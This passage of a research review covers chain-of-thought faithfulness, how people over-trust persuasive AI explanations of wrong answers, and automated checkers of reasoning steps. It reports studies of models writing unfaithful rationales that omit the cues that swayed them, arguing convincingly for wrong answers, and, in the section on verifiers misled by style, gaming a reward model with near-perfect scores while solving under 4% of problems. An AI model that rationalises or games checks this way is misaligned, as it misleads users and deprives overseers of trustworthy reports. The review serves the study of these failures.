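Jia and Mu's results from inserting errors support this explanation. Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The datasets are not perfectly comparable because the school maths problems received different kinds of errors from the others. But within MMLU, where the format and kinds of error stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in the subject High School Psychology to 53.7% in Global Facts.

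Difficulty depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and followed the inserted errors more often on each. A small DeepSeek model trained on reasoning outputs was also less accurate than Gemma on all three, but it followed only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, so training can partly offset the effect of difficulty.

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, but the rationale is also more likely to have helped produce the answer, so it may more often show how the mistake was made. Early commitment is most common on easy questions, where the answer is usually right. It should do most harm when a model handles a hard question as if it were easy, or when a cue in the prompt supplies a wrong answer. The averages in these studies don't show how often either happens.

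### A leaning or a decision

An answer that researchers can extract early may still be open to change. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate two quantities at each point t in the reasoning:

π<sub>t</sub> = the probability that the model would be right if it answered now,

Φ<sub>t</sub> = the probability that it will be right if it continues.

Two rationales can have the same Φ<sub>t</sub> but very different values of π<sub>t</sub>. Suppose each has a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, but an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time for one and 25% for the other. Further reasoning is likely to hurt the first and help the second. A probe that only forecasts the final result can't distinguish them.

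The same distinction applies to Cox and colleagues' probe, which predicts the model's final answer. An accurate prediction could mean that the answer was already settled, or that the reasoning will reach it by a predictable route.

A forced answer shows what the model would answer at that point, but the answer can change as the reasoning continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer to a maths problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and gave a wrong answer instead. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right in only 32.2% of cases and matched the inserted answer in 64.4%. When they let the model continue, it finished with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The forced answers alone would have wrongly suggested that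 the insertion usually changed the model's final answer.

An answer can form before the rationale and still change when the rationale contradicts it. On anachronisms, where Cox and colleagues could predict the answer almost perfectly, replacing the rationale with an incorrect one changed more than half of the answers in every model. Removing the rationale changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need a rationale to reach their usual answer on most tasks, but they often followed a misleading one, and Cox and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

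In ordinary use, later reasoning rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin selected 379 points at which their model already had the right answer and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with the losses concentrated in a few problems.

Committing early to a right answer can be harmless, apart from the time spent on unnecessary text. The model may still have reasoned, because models can carry out several steps internally before they write anything, as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely does. The rationale may then be a poor record of how the model found the answer but still give a reader a sound argument for it.

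Less early commitment to an answer does not guarantee a better rationale. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rationales from a stronger DeepSeek model. The model's answers became more accurate, but the share of its written steps that a language-model judge marked as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. One possible explanation was that the model had learned to choose an answer first and invent reasons afterwards.

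The researchers measured the probability of each model's eventual answer before the rationale and after each step. Before the rationale, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained model's answer also became stable slightly later, at step 1.69 on average instead of 1.35, so its extra errors didn't come from settling on an answer earlier.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that this rules out the simple version of answer-first rationalisation. That conclusion is too strong if it describes the trained model rather than the effect of training. With four options, 0.64 is far above chance. The answer was also usually stable by the second step of rationales that averaged seven steps, so much of the later text could still have been justification.

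### Fixed answers and gradual nudges

A hint could lead a model to a wrong answer without settling that answer before the reasoning begins. According to the essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a hint makes small changes throughout the rationale. It might raise the chance of one supporting sentence from 5% to 10%, or make the model less likely to go back and question a weak step. Each sentence looks normal, but the changes add up. The model doesn't mention the hint because doing so wouldn't help solve the problem.

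The essay reports a test on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer, and kept rationales that reached this answer without citing the professor. They then copied the first part of each rationale into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer.

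As in Zaman and Srivastava's test of indirect effects, the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning. But the gradual rise doesn't show whether the hint nudged the model towards the wrong answer as it wrote or the model had settled on that answer early. A model that had already settled on it might also write one supporting sentence after another, and those sentences would make a fresh attempt more likely to reach the same answer.

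Tracking the model's confidence while the hint is still present is a more direct test. Confidence should be high before the rationale if the answer was fixed from the start, but should rise during the rationale if the hint works gradually. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' planted-cue results, described earlier, include both patterns, so neither account fits every model. The models whose confidence rose resemble the one in the essay.

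A probe can also detect the effect of a hint before the rationale starts. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used such probes to predict motivated reasoning, in which a model works towards a particular conclusion instead of following the evidence. The prediction could work because the hint had already fixed the answer, or because the probe detected that the model was unsure and therefore easier to sway.

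Motivated reasoning can come from training as well as from a hint in the prompt. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that it increased as they used reinforcement learning to train a model towards behaviour that conflicted with its later instructions. They also point out that a rationale can faithfully record motivated reasoning.

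## How people judge convincing explanations of wrong answers

Most people who read a rationale can judge it only from the answer, the text itself and what they already know. They can't probe the model's activations or compare hundreds of outputs with and without a cue. In user studies, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. They call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong answer. They usually call the accompanying text an explanation, and they test whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

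### Accepting wrong answers to exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used physics, chemistry and maths problems from JEE-Bench, which draws on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant saw eight problems with AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right. The study was meant to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem, which is probably too little time for most people to solve the problems themselves.

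The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

The study's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

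False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with the reasoning trace and 43.6% with the summary. This differs from the chance that a reader accepts a wrong answer, because it also depends on how many right answers the reader accepts. For example, if two readers each judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, both might accept 50 of the wrong ones. If the first also accepts 50 right answers and the second accepts 75, their false trust is 50% and 40% respectively, although they are equally good at rejecting wrong answers.

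False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If someone accepts 54% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones, their false trust is 42% when half of the answers are wrong and 7% when a tenth are.

The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the published rates:

wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = false trust × share of all answers accepted / share of answers that are wrong.

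Readers of the reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, so they accepted 54% of the wrong ones (0.419 × 0.645 / 0.5). The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each group accepted.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51% |
| Reasoning trace | 54% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% |

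Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, four from each of 25 people, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The highest and lowest figures differ by 11 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, or more if one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and explanations persuade people to accept more answers, and that seeing arguments on both sides reduces false trust. But people accepted about as many wrong answers with the trace as without it, so the extra answers they accepted must have been mostly right. People who saw both arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the trace, but also fewer right ones, and the two groups judged the same share of answers correctly, about 60%.

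### Explanations written to defend a wrong answer

In some experiments, researchers tell a model to argue for a wrong answer, so its explanations are post-hoc rationalisations by design. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 commonsense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and had three models argue for it. Annotators rated how convincing that answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

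The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. The study shows that such explanations can persuade people, but it is poor evidence about which model's explanations are the most persuasive. The first ratings should have been about equal, since the questions were the same and the annotators hadn't yet read any explanations. Instead, they differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any model's explanations added. GPT-4's explanations produced the largest increase, but the answers it explained still ended with the lowest rating.

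The annotators also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. A model can defend a wrong answer with true statements if it changes what the question is about. In one example, GPT-4 was given a sentence describing two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and a shorter sentence in which two boys threw pebbles into water. The shorter sentence follows from the longer one, but GPT-4 had to argue that the longer one neither implied nor contradicted it. GPT-4 pointed out that the shorter sentence left out the boys' clothes, which is true but irrelevant.

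Convincing explanations of wrong answers can sway people even on everyday matters they understand well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to 100 commonsense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other.

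Arguments for right answers lowered the ratings of those answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two datasets. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues that it is merely plausible. Because arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings of those answers, the gap between right and wrong answers narrowed from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first dataset and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters could explain some of these changes. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more often than honest ones.

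Wrong explanations also mislead people when nobody asked the model for a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 ten Wikipedia passages and asked it whether a claim was true and why. The claims came from a dataset whose writers tried to fool other people. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of them correctly. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five groups, then judged 20 claims each. The table shows how often the participants were right.

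| What participants saw | GPT-3.5's explanation was right | GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did, and readers needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help at all. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Each figure in the last column comes from only about 70 judgements, but the drop is large.

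### Flaws that readers notice

Some participants did reject GPT-3.5's wrong explanations. Among those who had only the explanation, the most common reason, given in 40.7% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

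Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of contradictions in AI explanations. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers had prepared 12 explanations for wrong answers, and three were inconsistent. In one, the AI's answer was "yes" to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

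People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it wasn't. Kim and colleagues thought most people would be able to notice the contradictions, but most readers still accepted the answer. There were only three inconsistent explanations, so part of the difference could come from the questions rather than the contradictions. Noticing contradictions also doesn't help when a rationale is coherent, and GPT-3.5's rationales for cued wrong answers were coherent about half of the time.

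Missing reasons are harder to notice than false or contradictory ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers left some texts intact and edited an error into the others. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

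| Edit to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers detected invented details and contradictions about twice as often as missing steps, after subtracting false alarms on intact reasoning. Moral questions make this a demanding test because readers can't look up the right verdict, but asking people to look for an error probably made them more alert than usual. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", made readers less likely to report an error but barely changed how much they agreed with the verdict.

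An unmentioned cue is even harder to notice than a missing step, because it needn't leave a gap in the argument. Many people also have no reason to suspect a cue. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine interpreted its responses as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answer. Some of them got that impression from the step-by-step layout of maths solutions.

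Long explanations are also harder to judge. In an early study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a tool for finding errors in reasoning traces, participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive and that they had trouble connecting premises with conclusions. Some checked individual steps by searching the web or relying on what they knew.

### Explanations with the evidence beside them

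Whether explanations increase over-reliance seems to depend partly on how easily people can check them. Kim and colleagues added links to real, mostly accurate sources to some answers. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
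| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high because the study used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Sources alone lowered this agreement by ten points, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the reduction. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65.3% to 27.6% when an explanation was added.

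The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may exist simply because careful people are more likely to open sources.

Explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance in a study that provided evidence on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, which the model wrote from a prompt with three exemplars. Another group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence score. People could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

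Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant, but Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed an increase of a few points. The 4.0-point rise with verdict explanations is close to the 4.6-point rise that Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers without sources. The two studies' results on the effect of explanations therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

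The studies differ much more in how often people accepted wrong answers. Several features of the design by Warren and colleagues probably contributed. Participants could reject a verdict without knowing the right one, and the claims were not chosen for being ones that most people got wrong. The evidence was also easy to reach, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Some used the documents to test the explanation itself, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, concludes that users often relied on the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

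Even here, explanations partly replaced checking. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research, consistent with these results, which found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Noticing a contradiction takes almost no effort, and comparing a short explanation with two documents takes a few minutes. But most participants probably couldn't solve a JEE problem in the time they had, so they could test little of the reasoning trace.

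The same principle may explain why passages didn't stop wrong explanations from misleading Si and colleagues' participants. People given both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for those given only the passages, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. The ten passages averaged 188 words each, so they took far more reading than the explanation. For almost a fifth of the claims, they also lacked some of the evidence needed to judge the claim.

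### Arguments for and against

Another way to make checking easier is to show the opposing case. When GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, arguments on both sides raised Si and colleagues' participants from 35% to 56% accuracy. When it was right, they lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Which format is better overall depends on how often the model is right. If that probability is p, the two formats give equal accuracy when

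0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. By these figures, a single explanation leads to more correct judgements whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time. Arguments on both sides could still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

The loss occurs because a model can often generate a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. GPT-3.5 generated a supporting argument that repeated this ranking and an opposing argument that correctly ranked him fifth, and some readers believed the supporting argument.

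GPT-3.5 was supposed to argue for opposite answers, but sometimes both arguments supported the same one, which helped participants identify the weaker side. This accounted for 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their judgements. A model that is better at defending false claims would provide this clue less often.

When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, ratings of wrong answers hardly moved (up 0.05 points on one dataset and down 0.17 on the other), but ratings of right answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65. On the first dataset, the gap between right and wrong answers was 0.97 points, no better than with favourable arguments alone. On the second, it partly recovered, to 1.46. As in the exam study, people who saw both sides became more doubtful of right answers as well as wrong ones.

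Results are better when the two sides answer each other, perhaps because rebuttals point out errors that readers might miss. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. Among those who began with mainstream views, advice from one adviser was also about twice as likely as a debate to leave them wrong but more confident (20.0% of cases, against 9.9%). Style can still sway judgements in a debate, however. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetorical tactics such as jargon and extra length shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

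### Learning which explanations to distrust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become more sceptical after several bad explanations. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. The conversations were live, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade than a fixed text would.

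Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Participants had not learned which assistant to trust from the conversations alone. Their reliance tended to be high at the start, and it fell only when they saw evidence that the assistant had been wrong.

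## Checking the written steps for errors

Most of the readers in these studies lacked the time or knowledge to check every step of a rationale. A verifier is a program that takes a question and a rationale, sometimes with source documents, and tries to find steps that are false or don't follow from what came before. Ye and Durrett's word-overlap calibrator was a crude forerunner that compared a rationale's words with the source but didn't check the logic.

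### Working through a wrong rationale

In a full check, the verifier splits the rationale into steps and finds each step's premises, which are the earlier steps or outside facts it relies on. It then compares factual claims with a source, checks that each inference follows from its premises, and reports the first step that fails. The table applies this check to a wrong rationale for the ferry question.

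| Step | Premises | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harrow leaves at 9:10 and takes 40 minutes. | The question | Both figures match | Correct |
| 2. So Harrow arrives at 10:00. | Step 1 | 9:10 plus 40 minutes is 9:50 | Wrong (first error) |
| 3. Calder leaves at 9:00 and takes 55 minutes. | The question | Both figures match | Correct |
| 4. So Calder arrives at 9:55. | Step 3 | 9:00 plus 55 minutes is 9:55 | Correct |
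| 5. So Calder arrives first. The answer is Calder. | Steps 2 and 4 | 9:55 is earlier than 10:00 | Follows, but from a false premise |

Researchers disagree about how to label step 5, a sound inference from a faulty premise. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call it an accumulation error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for verifiers, asks only for the first error, so later steps need no label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark, counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong. A verifier's score therefore depends partly on how the benchmark labels such steps.

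### Entailment models and premise graphs

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, as in E-SNLI. A verifier can use one to check a claim against a source passage and a conclusion against the earlier steps.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark that separates checking facts from checking logic. Annotators marked each step as a factual claim, which they checked against Wikipedia paragraphs, or as an inference, which they checked against the previous steps. The language models of the time made far more errors of attribution (77%) than of logic (18%), and only about a fifth of their rationales were correct throughout. Verifiers were better at checking attribution than logic, and they improved when they looked for each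 kind of error separately. Two years later, Chu and colleagues' evidence checkers had much the same weakness and missed most failures of logic.

A premise graph reduces the amount of text a verifier must read at once. In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, which labels every step, a language model first lists the earlier steps that each step depends on. It then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those premises only. To check step 4 of the ferry rationale, for instance, it would read step 3 but not the false arrival time in step 2. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks steps that are sound in themselves but depend on faulty premises as accumulation errors.

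If the first stage misses a premise, a valid step can look unsupported, but including an unnecessary premise does little harm. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises. The table shows how often it then labelled steps correctly in solutions with wrong answers.

| Type of step | Full solution shown | Only the premises shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Error in the step itself | 48.2% | 55.1% |
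| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

When GPT-4o saw the full solution, it tended to mark steps correct. Narrowing the context helped most with accumulation errors, but GPT-4o still missed more than half of them. Narrowing the context can also make a weak model less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and Mukherjee and colleagues disagreed with its error labels in 5 of the 71 cases they inspected.

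### Translation into formal logic

Formal logic provides a stricter test of whether a step follows. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step into a formula, and a program called Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those already established or contradicts them.

Their example concerns a rule that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes

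age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.

The birth year alone doesn't imply this, so the language model proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, Z3 can now derive the step. It could not derive "at most 15" from the same premise. If every step passes, the output is a list of the premises the argument depends on. If a step fails, the output gives the reason: a contradiction, no adequate premise, or no successful translation.

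Feng and colleagues applied this to rationales from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from their published rates.

| Task | Rationales that passed | Answer right after a pass | Answer right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
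| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the logic puzzles, whether a rationale passes the check is a useful guide to whether its answer is right. On the other two tasks, most rationales failed even though most answers were right, so rejecting every answer with a failed rationale would discard most answers for a small gain in accuracy. Rationales failed most often because they lacked an adequate premise.

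Z3's results are exact, but only for the formulas it receives. The language model may mistranslate a step or supply a false premise. The second risk is serious because the model's task is to supply a premise that makes the step follow. For example, the bad argument "Harrow leaves later, so it arrives first" becomes valid if the model adds "Ferries that leave later arrive first." To catch such premises, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge them, so this part of the check is no more formal than any other model's opinion. The model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

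Claude also revised its rationales using reports of the failed checks. On the logic puzzles, the share of rationales that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other tasks, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. Using a verifier to improve explanations therefore risks producing a better defence of a wrong answer without correcting it.

*VeryTrace* also converts rationales into a structured form and turns their quantities into expressions that a computer can run. This suits errors like the false arrival time in the ferry rationale, where the verifier only has to redo a sum.

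### Trained scorers and model judges

A process reward model is a network trained to take a question and a solution and score each reasoning step. The user chooses a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions and to train other models.

A step can score highly without being valid because, as Pandit and colleagues point out, these models estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer. In the chocolate rationale, subtracting an unexplained 6 gives the right answer, so such a model could score that step highly.

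A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to criticise a rationale. It takes the question, the steps and any reference material, and returns a verdict on each step or the number of the first wrong one, usually with an explanation. Judges need no special training and can work on any subject, but Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that models struggled to locate the first mistake in students' solutions even when given the correct solution. The models did better when they first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the student's approach.

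### Tests of step checking

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error. In one, Qwen2-7B had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°. It then stated that cosine is symmetric about 180°, which is true, and inferred that

cos θ = cos(180° − θ),

which is false, because the two sides have opposite signs. The remaining steps follow from this formula and lead to 28. The right answer is 152. A reader who remembers that cosine has some such symmetry could easily accept the false formula.

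The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad problems. Fewer than 1% of the solutions with wrong answers had no error that the experts could find. A perfect verifier would therefore flag nearly every wrong answer in this collection, but also about half of the right ones on the hardest problems. These proportions exclude about 30% of the solutions, which Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three of up to five experts gave the same verdict.

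The best model in the original *ProcessBench* tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 out of 100, but those tests date from 2024 and used solutions from fairly weak models. *Hard2Verify* is a harder test, with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a verifier couldn't just compare the final answer with one it remembered. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct.

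Both benchmarks use a score that punishes indiscriminate approval. If T is the share of correct steps that a verifier accepts and N is the share of wrong steps that it catches, the score is

2TN / (T + N).

A verifier that accepts everything has T = 1 and N = 0, so it scores 0. The table's T and N are calculated from the scores that Pandit and colleagues published. The last column applies the same formula to locating the first error. There, N is the share of flawed solutions in which the model found that error, and T is the share of sound solutions that it accepted.

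| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Score for the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5 |

The weaker judges accepted nearly every step, whether or not it was correct. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 for locating the first error on *ProcessBench*. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3 between the two benchmarks. These tests date from October 2025. Newer models probably do better, but the errors in the solutions they write are also harder to find. All three models that wrote the solutions were better at catching errors in Claude's solutions, which were the weakest, than in the other two sets.

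Many of the missed errors were gaps in the argument, which human readers also find hard to notice. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single value and then treated it as true in general. A fairly strong open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how it checks the steps. GPT-5's score for locating the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it had to label every step instead of naming the error directly, though several weaker models did worse this way. More reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61.5 at its lowest setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, perhaps because none of them involved careful reading.

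Other benchmarks cover more kinds of error and more subjects. *PRMBench*, by Song, Su and colleagues, tests process reward models on finer categories of error, using mistakes that a language model inserted into correct solutions. Inserted mistakes may make verifiers look better than they are. In Mukherjee and colleagues' GSM8K data, GPT-4o labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors, but only 53.8% in solutions with natural errors. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues provide more than 100,000 annotated medical, legal and academic-review examples for testing judges on long texts.

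### Verifiers misled by style

Fluent reasoning can mislead models as well as people. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weaker judge models accepted more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. Stronger judges were more selective, and some became more accurate. The reasoning's fluency and factuality both affected the verdicts. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that judges, including models trained to reason at length, could favour text structured like reasoning even when its logic was flawed.

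Process reward models have similar faults. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five of them on 4,687 solutions, changing features such as the number of steps, their order and how confidently they were worded. Padding solutions with extra steps produced a score-inflation rate of 47.6% in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Math-Shepherd was the most sensitive to step position.

The danger grows when a model trains against such a scorer. *Reward Under Attack* describes a model that learned to get almost perfect scores while solving less than 4% of the maths problems correctly. The same study found that scorers gave stable scores to reworded correct solutions but often missed errors deliberately introduced into the logic. Stable scores across rewordings therefore do not show that a scorer is checking whether the argument works. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, also found existing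 scorers unreliable when applied to reasoning models.

A judge model's explanation of its verdict may be no more faithful than the rationale it is checking. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), irrelevant cues changed judges' verdicts, sometimes sharply, but the judges rarely mentioned the cues. A fluent criticism of a step therefore does not prove that the judge found the fault by reading the step.

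Simple agreement rates can hide these weaknesses. Norman and colleagues (2026) compared 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, using about 541,000 judgements. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, the correction lowered the judges' figures by 33 to 41 points. The same problem arises with reasoning steps. On *Hard2Verify*, a judge that approved everything would agree with the mathematicians on 58% of steps, but its kappa would be 0.

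### From a verdict on the steps to a verdict on the answer

A real error in a step that the answer depends on is a good reason to withhold the answer, at least until someone has checked it another way. The error means that the rationale doesn't justify the answer, but the answer may still be right. *ProcessBench* includes flawed solutions with right answers.

Errors are harder to establish when a premise can't be looked up or calculated. In Chua and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's argument treated a falling stock of capital goods as a sign of investment. That argument would pass a logic check, and a source might make its premise look reasonable. The verifier, like a human reader, would need some knowledge of economics to reject it.

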